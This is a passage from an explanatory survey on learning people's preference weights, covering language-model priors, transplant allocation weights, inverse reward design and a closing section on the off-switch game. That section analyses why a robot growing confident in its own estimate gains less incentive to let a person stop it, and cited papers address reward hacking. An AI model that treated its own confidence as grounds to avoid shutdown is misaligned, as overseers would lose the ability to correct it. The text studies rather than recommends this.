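On the most cautious reading, the planner uses the driver's sentence only to choose features, so it adds motorway distance to its list but infers nothing about r. If it gives r a prior that is symmetric around zero, like the one over the robot's unit ball, the expected value of r is zero and the planner picks the motorway. It would have to ask a question first to avoid recommending what the driver complained about.

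It is also uncertain which feature of a route matters to the driver. If she dreads merging into fast traffic, the planner should count how often she joins a motorway. The mixed route and the motorway route each join one once, so the mixed route is 15 minutes slower with no fewer merges and can never be the best. It would be useful to ask her whether she would drive 65 minutes longer to avoid one short stretch of motorway, because if she says no, the hard constraint was wrong.

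Some limits, such as the space on a shelf, are hard constraints even when the user's wishes are uncertain. A person may want an arrangement of objects that doesn't physically fit, so *APRICOT* combines a language model and questions to the user with a robot planner that respects geometric constraints.

### Priors from a language model

A language model can also supply a prior before the user has said anything. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) ask a model for trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. If each franc has a weight of −1, an answer of 30 francs an hour gives each minute a weight of −0.5. The program rescales the weights by how much each feature varies and centres a Gaussian prior on them, with the same standard deviation for every weight.

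They tested this on real people's choices from seven public datasets. Six come from surveys with hypothetical options and one from diaries of actual trips in London. The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly for 100 test users per dataset, before it was given any of those users' choices.

| Choices | Uninformed prior | Prior from language model | Direct prediction by language model | Prior from other people's choices |
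|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 62.5 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 61.9 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or petrol car, US | 48.5 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 74.5 |

The uninformed prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, so it contains no information about whether people prefer more or less of a feature. On the two travel datasets it did worse than random guessing, which makes the language model's advantage there look somewhat larger than it is. On the London, electric-car and beer data, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after a single observed choice.

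Arcanjo and colleagues also measure how useful the prior is by the number of people a company would have to survey to do equally well. By log-loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, that number is between about 6 and 40. By accuracy, it is at most about 6, except for beer, where it is about 65. On most datasets, a generic description such as "a US car buyer" worked almost as well as a detailed profile, so most of the benefit came from what the language model had learnt about the task. All seven datasets are public, and the language model's training text may have included published results from some of them.

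### Calibration

If a language model's prior over users' weights is calibrated, about 90 per cent of the true weights should fall inside its 90 per cent ranges across many users. Nobody can check this directly with real users, because their choices don't reveal their exact weights, but existing evidence suggests that language models' ranges are far too narrow.

Arcanjo and colleagues asked for a plausible range around each trade-off in the Swiss travel data. With a prior based on those ranges, predictions barely improved as the program observed more choices. They had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the program learned as fast as it did with the fixed standard deviation, and its first predictions were then much worse. The factor of 16 comes from one dataset and measures speed of learning, so it only roughly indicates how overconfident the ranges were. Such overconfidence may explain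 why hard ranges did badly in MAPLE. If a user's true weight lies outside a hard range, its prior density is zero and stays zero however many comparisons the user makes.

Asking the language model the same question repeatedly didn't give a usable spread for the prior either. When Arcanjo and colleagues used the variation between eight answers as the prior's uncertainty, log-loss after six observed choices was 0.765, compared with 0.624 for the fixed standard deviation (lower is better). The variation reflected randomness in how the model generates text, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about the user. MAPLE partly avoids this problem because β_L keeps the distribution wide even when all the answers agree.

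AutoElicit, an earlier method that Arcanjo and colleagues used for comparison, prompts a language model for a mean and standard deviation for each weight and pools 100 answers. On the credit-card data, it predicted 66.1 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 51.0 per cent for the uninformed prior, but its log-loss was worse (0.758 against 0.693) because it assigned too much probability to its wrong predictions. Its log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's on six of the seven datasets.

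Language models that each give consistent answers can also disagree with one another. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models how likely travellers with various profiles were to choose each of 300 US airports as a destination. Each model's most likely destinations soon stabilised over repeated requests, but pairs of Llama models of different sizes had the same top five in fewer than 13 per cent of cases. Changing the model shifted the distribution more than changing the traveller or the wording did. Huang and colleagues did not compare the answers with real travellers' choices, but models that disagree this much can't all be well calibrated.

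The choice of language model affected results less for Arcanjo and colleagues, who asked the model for a few trade-offs instead of probabilities for hundreds of options. Most of the models they tried gave similar accuracy. The main exception was Gemma-3-12B, which gave implausibly large sums of money and was five or six percentage points less accurate on two datasets.

### Explicit weights or direct predictions

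A language model could predict directly which plan the user would choose, without using weights. Nobody would then have to list the features in advance or assume that value is linear. The driver could explain that she minds motorways only at night or in the rain, and the language model could take that into account without a new formula. In tests by Arcanjo and colleagues, direct prediction matched the prior on beer. Before any choices were observed, it did worse than the prior by a statistically significant margin only for London trips and credit cards.

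Arcanjo and colleagues gave the language model the same past choices that they used to update explicit weights. As these choices accumulated, the model's direct predictions fell further behind those based on the weights on four datasets, by up to 17 percentage points. However, they used a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and a stronger model might learn more from examples. Their datasets also describe every option by a fixed list of features, which suits a weighted sum.

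With explicit weights, a program can also calculate how uncertain it is about the user's preferences and whether a question is worth asking. Language models often handle this uncertainty badly on their own. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested how they respond when a user's preferences are established, have changed or are still unclear. The models often chose an unsuitable strategy, and responses that used less suitable strategies tended to be worse and less acceptable to users.

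Weights are also practical for route planning, because a planner may have to compare thousands of partial routes in a single search. A weighted sum takes almost no time to calculate, while calling a language model for each comparison would be slow and might produce inconsistent rankings.

Mahmud and colleagues add that people can inspect the weights before the planner acts on them. A driver who sees that the program would add two minutes to her journey to avoid each kilometre of motorway can correct the number or say that it should apply only at night. To do so, she must understand what the weight means and notice when it is wrong. Neither Mahmud and colleagues nor Arcanjo and colleagues tested whether people do.

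## Heart transplant allocation with elicited weights

A patient on a transplant waiting list cannot change the weights used to decide who gets the next organ, whereas a driver can change the weights in her route planner. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) learned weights for donor hearts from people's comparisons and used them to design an allocation policy. In their program, people compare results of the whole system, such as deaths on the waiting list, rather than choosing which patient should come first. When the United States set its weights for lungs, it asked people to choose between patients.

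### How the United States set its lung weights

Since March 2023, the US system has ranked the candidates for each donor lung by a weighted sum of nine ratings, each from 0 to 100, with the highest total first. The earlier rules, described in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), sorted candidates into 36 classes, mainly by distance, age and blood type. A very ill candidate 251 nautical miles from the donor could rank below a much healthier one at 249, because the nearest class ended at 250.

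Stewart, Wood and colleagues (*A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, 2021) fitted a weighted sum to 6,466 rankings for lungs from adult donors to find out what weights the old rules implied. Being 143 nautical miles closer to the donor's hospital was worth as much as 25 extra points on the 100-point scale of medical priority. The fit gave distance 81 per cent of the total weight, but Alcorn (*Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, 2020) points out that this figure comes from comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. With a maximum of 1,000 nautical miles, the same coefficients give distance 48 per cent.

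Alcorn also reports a survey of 196 people, mostly transplant hospital staff and patients. Each question named two features of a candidate, such as medical urgency and survival after the transplant, and asked which should count for more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). The analytic hierarchy process then turned the ratings into weights. Respondents saw only the features' names and had to imagine how large a difference in urgency or survival was at stake, although a weight has a definite meaning only for a stated range of the feature.

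| Feature of the candidate | Survey weight (%) | Adopted weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 18 | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | 19 | 25 |
| Age under 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 18 | 15 |
| Earlier living donor | 11 | 5 |
| Efficient placement, including distance | 10 | 10 |

The survey weights give each group of respondents equal influence, and the groups disagreed. Staff at organ recovery organisations put prior living donors first, while every other group put them last or second to last. The general public gave survival after the transplant 64 per cent of the weight when dividing it between survival and urgency, and hospital professionals gave it 44 per cent.

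The lung committee had ten sets of weights simulated before choosing one, rather than simply adopting the survey weights. In the simulations, the set it chose cut deaths on the waiting list from 435 to 260 and raised the median distance from 195 to 353 nautical miles. Another set, which gave urgency twice the weight of survival after the transplant, resulted in 231 deaths on the list, but 23.7 per cent of recipients died within two years instead of 23.4. Nobody in the survey had faced that trade-off. The committee also learnt from researchers at MIT that raising the weight on being under 18 above 30 per cent would bring children no further gain, so a weight in a ranking rule doesn't measure how much people value the result.

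### Asking about outcomes

Zilberstein and colleagues argue that questions about patients confuse means with ends. In their view, people should say what they want the system to achieve, and an optimisation program should work out which patients to choose. They settled on six features with the help of clinical experts:

- the average number of life years a recipient gains, compared with staying on the waiting list
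- the share of patients without a transplant who survive for a year after joining the list
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from socio-economically disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are hard to match because of blood type O or their antibodies
- the average distance a donor heart travels

In one question, option B offered 0.7 more life years per heart than option A and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But it had 95 fewer transplants a year, and its transplant rate for disadvantaged patients was 5.5 percentage points lower. The respondent could pick either option or answer "too close to call".

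Distance fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is itself largely a means. A long journey matters because it costs money and can damage the heart. If the predicted life years already account for that damage, a respondent who marks down long journeys because of it counts the damage twice.

### Why the function is linear

The value function is again a weighted sum, and higher values are better. The program reverses distance so that shorter distances score higher, and it scales every feature to run from 0 to 1.

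Zilberstein and colleagues justify the linear form by showing that the general problem is hard. A value function is monotone if improving a feature never lowers the value. They prove that finding the best compromise between just two people with arbitrary monotone functions can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of features.

The proof uses profiles, which are hypothetical lists of outcomes, with half the features at one high level and the rest at zero. No such profile is at least as good as another on every feature, so a monotone function can approve or reject each one independently. In the worst case, finding a profile that both people approve requires comparing their verdicts on nearly all of these profiles. There are 184,756 such profiles with 20 features, but only 20 profiles with six features.

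So the result matters less for hearts than it would for a problem with many features. It also doesn't single out linear functions, since an additive function can apply a separate curve to each feature. The lung score applies a curve to urgency because losing one day matters more to someone who can wait four days than to someone who can wait 100.

Linear functions need far fewer questions. Suppose the program has d features and must estimate every profile's score to within ε. Roughly (1/ε)ᵈ⁻¹ weight vectors are too far apart for any two to share an estimate. Each question has three possible answers, so Q questions can distinguish at most 3^Q vectors. Q must therefore be at least on the order of d·log(1/ε). For six features and ε = 0.05, this is about 14 questions, ignoring constant factors, and halving ε adds only about three more.

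Like minimax-regret methods, the program keeps a set of possible weights without a probability density over them, because Zilberstein and colleagues want worst-case guarantees. They also want to learn the weights themselves, not just enough about them to choose among today's policies, because donor supply and medical practice will change.

### Cutting planes, then sieving

In the first phase, each answer shrinks the set of possible weights, as in the polyhedral method from market research. To choose a question, the program finds the analytic centre of the set, a point well away from all its boundaries. Before the user answers any questions, the centre gives each feature a weight of 1/6. The program then constructs two profiles that score the same under the weights at the centre and differ in the direction where the set seems widest. After the user compares them, the program discards only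 the weights that contradict the answer by more than a small tolerance.

With two features, the first question could be a choice between (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), which both score 0.7 at equal weights. A user who picks (0.8, 0.6) must give the first feature more than half the total weight.

This works quickly at first but can stall before the estimate is precise, and there is no known limit on how many questions it might need. So if the program hasn't reached its target after 30 questions, it moves to a second phase, called sieving.

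Sieving searches for the user's favourite profile among those whose squared features add up to one. Under a linear function, the favourite always has its features in the same proportions as the weights. For example, weights in the ratio 3 to 4 make (0.6, 0.8) the best profile. Finding the favourite therefore reveals the weights:

1. Start with a grid of millions of profiles, fine enough to have one close to every possible favourite.
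2. Remove each profile that can't beat the current best one under any weights left from the first phase.
3. Draw a random sample from the rest and ask the user to sort it through pairwise comparisons.
4. Remove each profile that must be worse than the winner of the sample, given this order.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until only a few profiles remain, then ask for the favourite among them.

Step 4 can remove profiles that the user has never seen. If she prefers (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8), she would give up 0.2 of the second feature for 0.2 of the first. By linearity, she would also give up 0.4 for 0.4. She must then prefer (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1), since she would be giving up 0.4 of the second feature to gain 0.8 of the first.

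With error-free answers, the expected number of questions grows roughly as the square of d·log(1/ε), up to a further logarithmic factor. This is well above the theoretical minimum, but the cutting phase has no such guarantee. Errors weaken the guarantee, because counting a difference twice, as in the example, also doubles any error in the answer. Zilberstein and colleagues propose capping these multiples, and set the cap at 4. If each answer is off by at most 0.01, a wrongly removed profile can then beat the winner by at most about 0.04. With the cap, however, the limit on the number of questions is no longer guaranteed.

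Tests of the combined method used simulated users, with six features and 20 random weight vectors for each target accuracy. Asking random questions failed to reach the target within 250 questions. Sieving alone needed more than 100 questions at high accuracy, and cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. The combined method needed fewer questions than sieving, cutting planes or minimax regret. It needed about as many as attribute-wise binary search, a 2024 method by Ge and colleagues whose number of questions is close to the theoretical minimum.

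The comparison puts minimax regret at some disadvantage, because the method normally stops once it has found a good enough decision, but here it had to continue until the weights were accurate.

The combined method improved on binary search mainly when the simulated users made errors. In those cases, its estimates were about 30 per cent closer to the true weights. Even so, its error was as high as 0.35 at the highest noise level, against a target of 0.05. Cutting planes alone also worked well with noisy answers, so the advantage doesn't depend on sieving.

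### Twenty-six respondents

Zilberstein and colleagues then ran the program with people from academic communities. Twenty-six finished, answering 17 to 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 quit after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers excluded their answers.

Almost half of those who started are therefore missing from the results. If people who found the trade-offs distasteful or confusing were more likely to leave, the learned weights underrepresent them. Eight answers would have been too few to reach the target accuracy, but they would have narrowed the set of possible weights. A Bayesian method could have kept a broad posterior for each person who left.

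Of those who finished, 14 had doctorates, 15 lived in the US Northeast and one in the South. The published demographics don't show whether any were patients or transplant doctors. The study is large enough to test the method but too small to establish what Americans want from heart allocation.

Each person who finished then answered ten more questions, which the program did not use for learning. The learned weights predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers exactly. They predicted 80.0 per cent when the 12 "too close to call" answers were excluded, which count as correct only if the two scores are exactly equal.

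Zilberstein and colleagues also count a prediction as correct if the person's choice scores no more than a set tolerance below the alternative. Agreement rises to 83.3 per cent with a tolerance of 0.05 and to 91.2 per cent with one of 0.1. Some of this rise is automatic, because either answer counts as correct when the two options' scores differ by no more than the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 is also large for this problem, since the two best practical policies in their later tests differ by only 0.011.

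To check whether a linear function was too simple, the researchers gave language models the respondents' earlier answers and written explanations. For the thirteen people who had written at least one explanation, the linear weights correctly predicted 82.3 per cent of answers to further questions. The best language-model method, which also received the linear model's prediction as a hint, predicted 79.2 per cent. Without the hint, the three language models scored between 64.6 and 73.1 per cent.

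The gap between 82.3 and 79.2 per cent is four answers out of 130. The test gives no evidence that these language models captured anything the weights missed, but it checks linearity only indirectly. Two of the three models were small, and a language model can fail to predict a person's choices for many reasons. A more direct test would fit curved functions to the same answers and compare the predictions.

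### What the average weights mean

The table gives the average weights, along with the range each feature could take in the questions.

| Feature | Range | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 50 to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year | 40 to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 20 to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
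| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 20 to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Distance per heart | 0 to 1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Dividing each weight by its range gives exchange rates. With the average weights, one more life year per heart is worth about 3.9 percentage points of waiting-list survival, or 544 miles of travel.

As with the travel plans, the order of the weights depends on the range of each scale. If the life-year scale had run from 5 to 15 instead of 5 to 22, a person with the same exchange rates would have a weight of 0.26 on life years and 0.33 on waiting-list survival, so waiting-list survival would look like the top priority.

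In 2024, the official heart committee surveyed people about patients. The 702 responses gave 37.4 per cent of the weight to a medically urgent candidate and about 6 per cent to one with good post-transplant outcomes (Messick, 2024, *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024*). The committee did not expect to include post-transplant survival in the first version of its score.

The answers favored long lives when the question was about the system and urgency when it was about patients, but the wording may not explain the difference, because the respondents and the features also differed. A very sick patient who would die soon without a heart can gain many life years from one, so the life-year feature partly rewards urgency too. Asking the same people both kinds of question would show how much the wording matters.

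The averages also hide large differences between respondents. The standard deviation of the weight on hard-to-match patients is larger than the mean, so a few people must have given this feature a lot of weight while most gave it little. A travel planner could handle such differences by showing several plans and letting each user choose, but a transplant system needs one policy for everyone.

Zilberstein and colleagues average the weights because the policy that scores best under the average weights also has the highest average score across the respondents. The average depends on how the program first scales each person's weights. Suppose one person cares only about the first of two features and another cares about both equally. If each person's weights sum to one, the second feature has 25 per cent of the total weight in the average. If each person's squared weights sum to one, it has 29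 per cent, because the second person's weights then add up to more than one. Zilberstein and colleagues note that their method would also work with other rules for combining preferences, such as ones that aim for fairness.

### From weights to a policy

The allocation program has to choose a recipient for each heart before it is known which donors and patients will arrive later. An integer program first computed the best allocation in hindsight for past cases from January to March 2019, using the average weights. A neural network then learned to imitate those decisions by adding a correction to each patient's predicted life years. The patient with the highest total gets the heart.

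Zilberstein and colleagues tested this policy in a simulation of April to December 2019, built from real donor and patient records. They compared it with current US practice, which ranks patients in 68 tiers, and with a greedy rule that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most life years.

| Result | Current practice | Greedy rule | Optimised policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
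| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Value | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
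| Share of the best value | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The shares in the last row depend on where each feature's scale starts. If the life-year scale began at 0 instead of 5, with each year worth the same, every policy would score about 0.11 higher. Current practice would then reach 0.73 of the best value instead of 0.66, though nothing would change for patients. A safer measure is how much of the gap between current practice and the best value each policy closes, because the starting point cancels out. The greedy rule closes about 77 per cent of the gap and the optimised policy about 84 per cent.

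Most of the improvement therefore needs no elicited weights. Using them closes a further 7 per cent of the gap, mainly by raising transplant rates for disadvantaged and hard-to-match patients. This may be a substantial gain to those patients, particularly since the greedy rule gives hard-to-match patients fewer transplants than current practice does.

The optimised policy beats current practice on every feature except distance, which rises by about 20 per cent. A person who otherwise shared the average priorities would have to put more than half of the total weight on distance to prefer current practice. The disagreement among respondents and the small sample of 26 therefore hardly affect this comparison. The choice between the greedy rule and the optimised policy depends more on the weights, because someone who cares only about life years would prefer the greedy rule.

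The life years are a bigger source of uncertainty, and they account for about 90 per cent of the optimised policy's gain over current practice. Nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else, so the simulation uses statistical predictions. If these are too optimistic for some pairs of patient and donor, a policy that favours pairs with high predictions will tend to choose those, and its real benefit will be smaller than the simulated one.

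Hospitals may also respond to new rules in ways that old records can't show. Under the current rules, more than 60 per cent of adults in the most urgent category are there through an exception their hospital requested, according to committee minutes from OPTN (2025), the national transplant network.

In July 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network, paused work on a weighted score for hearts until further notice, according to the same minutes. That September, OPTN (2025) gave the major reason as concern about organs going to patients out of the official order.

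The weights for lungs also remain in dispute. In a letter with 17 other patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected to a November 2025 decision to move points from features such as blood type and short stature to travel efficiency. According to the letter, the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change, and modelling showed it would increase waiting-list deaths. In the 2020 lung survey, the 2024 heart survey and the study by Zilberstein and colleagues, respondents gave distance or efficient placement the lowest weight.

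## Treating a designer's reward function as evidence

The committee that set the US lung weights chose them after seeing simulations of ten sets. Its choice is good evidence of what its members want in the simulated situations, and weaker evidence of what they want in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning to robots. A designer writes the weights of a reward function and checks that they lead to good behaviour in the settings she has in mind. The robot's program then treats her weights as evidence about the true ones, much as it would treat her answer to a question.

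In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to avoid grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, so she never thinks about lava. A robot that takes her weights literally may drive through it.

### From written weights to a posterior

Let w̃ be the weights the designer writes and φ̃ the features the robot would collect on average if it followed them in the training environment. The model assumes that she is more likely to write weights that lead to behaviour she values:

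P(w̃ | w) is proportional to exp(β w · φ̃)

Here w is the true weight vector and β measures how good she is at choosing weights. The posterior is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w), with Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w · φ̃(v)) dv

The integral runs over every weight vector v the designer could have written, and φ̃(v) is the behaviour that v would have produced in training.

Suppose a robot loses one point for each cell it crosses, g more points for each grass cell and l more for each lava cell. The true g is 0 or 2 and the true l is 0 or 10, with all four combinations equally likely. The designer can write any of these combinations into the reward function. Her training map has no lava. It has a dirt route of 8 cells and a shortcut of 5 cells, 3 of them grass. She writes g = 2 and l = 0, which sends the robot along the dirt route.

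The dirt route scores −8 under all four combinations, so exp(β w · φ̃) doesn't favour any of them. All the information comes from Z(w), which measures how good the alternatives would have been. If the designer didn't mind grass, writing g = 0 would have given her the shortcut and a score of −5, so she would probably have done that. With β = 1, g = 2 has a posterior probability of 95 per cent. The value of l makes no difference to any route on the training map, so 0 and 10 are still equally likely, even though she wrote 0.

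Calculating Z(w) exactly is usually impossible, because the program would have to solve a planning problem for every weight vector the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a sample of weight vectors. The other integrates over trajectories, as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour her weights produce in training. The program can then use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations.

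### Planning around unforeseen lava

A robot that maximises expected reward uses only the average weights and ignores how uncertain they are, so a broad posterior doesn't make it cautious by itself. Suppose the next map has a direct route of 4 cells, one of them lava, and a detour of 10 dirt cells. The direct route scores −4 if lava is harmless and −14 if it isn't. If both are equally likely, its expected score is −9, so the robot still chooses it over the detour, which scores −10.

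Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a worst-case rule. The program draws a sample of weight vectors wᵢ from the posterior and looks for the trajectory that maximises

Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ)

where sₜ is the state at step t. In the example, this rule picks the detour. Taking the minimum separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole trajectory, probably because a single sampled vector would then have to contain the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

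Unlike expected reward, the worst-case rule can change its choice depending on where each feature's scale starts. If the program shifts the scales so that one action's features are all zero, it will choose that action unless another is better under every sampled vector. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when they measured each feature relative to its average in training. Minimax regret avoids the problem because it uses only differences between plans.

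"Inverse Reward Design" reports experiments on small grids called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps included 5 per cent lava. In one version, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. In both versions, a robot that inferred a posterior over the true weights entered lava less often than one that took the written weights literally.

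The harder versions had no indicator for lava, only 50 numerical measurements per cell. The method did about as well as before when the designer's reward was a linear function of these measurements. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the behaviour the method learned from was then planned using those labels, which are not a linear function of the measurements. Taking the written weights literally also worked less well in this version, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

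The designers were simulated, and in the versions with indicators the researchers picked the written weights at random. Like the Bradley–Terry model, this one assumes that errors are independent. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. On the map above, asking whether lava is harmful would raise the expected score to −7, which is better than either route chosen without asking.

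*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to designers who write a set of weights for each of several environments. The program treats each set as a separate observation and combines them into one posterior. This made the designers' work easier and improved the robot's performance. A forum project, *risk averse batch active inverse reward design*, updates the posterior as batches of test data arrive.

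Recent work keeps the distinction between the written reward and the true one but uses it differently. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models the true reward as a random variable that a written reward only approximates. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the idea during learning, weakening updates wherever the written reward is likely to be far from the true one.

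### A feature missing from the list

Inverse reward design works only if the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that records terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. No weighted sum of the three colours is likely to rank terrain as the designer would. Weighted sums are still common because they keep the inference manageable and easy to explain, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes.

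A missing feature can be hard to notice because the posterior may appear to keep improving. Suppose a travel planner's value function includes only time and cost, but the traveller also cares about changing planes. She would pay $100 to save an hour and $400 to avoid a change. The planner asks her to compare a direct flight with a cheaper one that takes four hours longer and involves a change. She would pay up to $800 more for the direct flight.

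| Extra fare for the direct flight | Her answer | The planner's conclusion about an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | Pays | Worth more than $150 |
| $1,000 | Refuses | Worth less than $250 |
| $700 | Pays | Worth more than $175 |
| $900 | Refuses | Worth less than $225 |

If cost is in hundreds of dollars, the planner now places the weight on time between 0.64 and 0.69. Her true trade-off corresponds to a weight of 0.50, which has a posterior probability of zero. Her answers are consistent with each other, and more questions of this kind would only narrow the range around $200 an hour. If the planner then chooses between two direct flights, it will pay $600 to save her four hours that she values at $400.

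The error shows up only if the questions separate time saved from changes avoided. Suppose the planner offers to save her four hours for $500 and for $700, and asks about each price twice, once where the faster trip avoids a change and once where both flights are direct. She accepts both prices when it avoids a change but neither when both flights are direct. The planner's features don't distinguish these cases, so it records opposite answers to the same questions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best explanation is that she answers at random (β = 0).

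### Detecting the gap

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn this symptom into a test. Most methods fix β in advance. Theirs estimates β together with the weights, using a cost function in which lower is better:

P(ξ | w, β) is proportional to exp(−β w · φ(ξ))

The program keeps the length of w fixed so that values of β are comparable. If some weight vector explains a person's demonstration well, the posterior concentrates on that vector and a high β. If none does, the posterior spreads over all the vectors at the lowest values of β. In that case, the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the input. Merker and colleagues use a separate β for each feature to find listed features that a teacher neglected, whereas this single β can show that the list itself is incomplete.

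To test this, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The program had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the program assigned a high β to the correct weights for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the program had no feature for, it correctly found that no weights explained the demonstrations.

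The test sometimes failed when the person stood somewhere else. Some paths that avoided the person's body then also avoided the laptop, and the program inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. The travel planner made the same error, and here only demonstrations that passed close to the laptop revealed it.

The program could also raise a false alarm. Distance from the table was on the list of features, and the best path under that feature lowered the cup immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked like noise, but all 12 demonstrations together led to the right answer.

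A second version of the method handles pushes on the arm while it is moving. It compares the force u that a person applies with u*, the smallest force that would change the listed features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the force and λ is how much the person minds effort. Pushing the cup straight down brings it closer to the table efficiently, but pushing it mostly sideways doesn't, so a person who does that probably had another purpose, such as turning the cup upright. The lower β is, the less the program changes its weights.

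In a study with 12 other people, this version made significantly smaller errors than a fixed β when the corrections concerned a missing feature (p = 0.001). The difference wasn't significant when the feature was on the list. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning, but they didn't find that the robot understood or completed the task any better. Ignoring an unexplained push protects the existing weights, but it doesn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright.

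Bobu and colleagues add that a richer list of features makes gaps harder to detect, because some combination of weights can usually explain a few inputs. A low β could mean either that a feature is missing or that the model of how people behave is wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly how far people's behaviour can depart from the standard models before a program infers their rewards incorrectly.

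### The off-switch game

If nobody can be sure that the list of features is complete, it is important that people can stop a machine that is doing the wrong thing. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that uncertainty about a person's preferences gives a machine a reason to let her stop it. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise her value but has only a distribution over U, which could come from a posterior over her weights.

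Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person judges correctly, she allows the action when U is +10 and stops it when U is −10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 on average by leaving the switch working.

In general, the incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

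where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. If she always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for the value of a question, because her decision tells the robot whether U is positive.

The incentive weakens if the robot becomes more confident or the person makes mistakes. The table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −10.

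| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who is always right | Wait for a person who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

With these payoffs, the robot should wait only if the probability that the person judges correctly is higher than the probability that the action is good. Each answer that narrows the posterior therefore tends to give the robot less reason to accept correction. This isn't always a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

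They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

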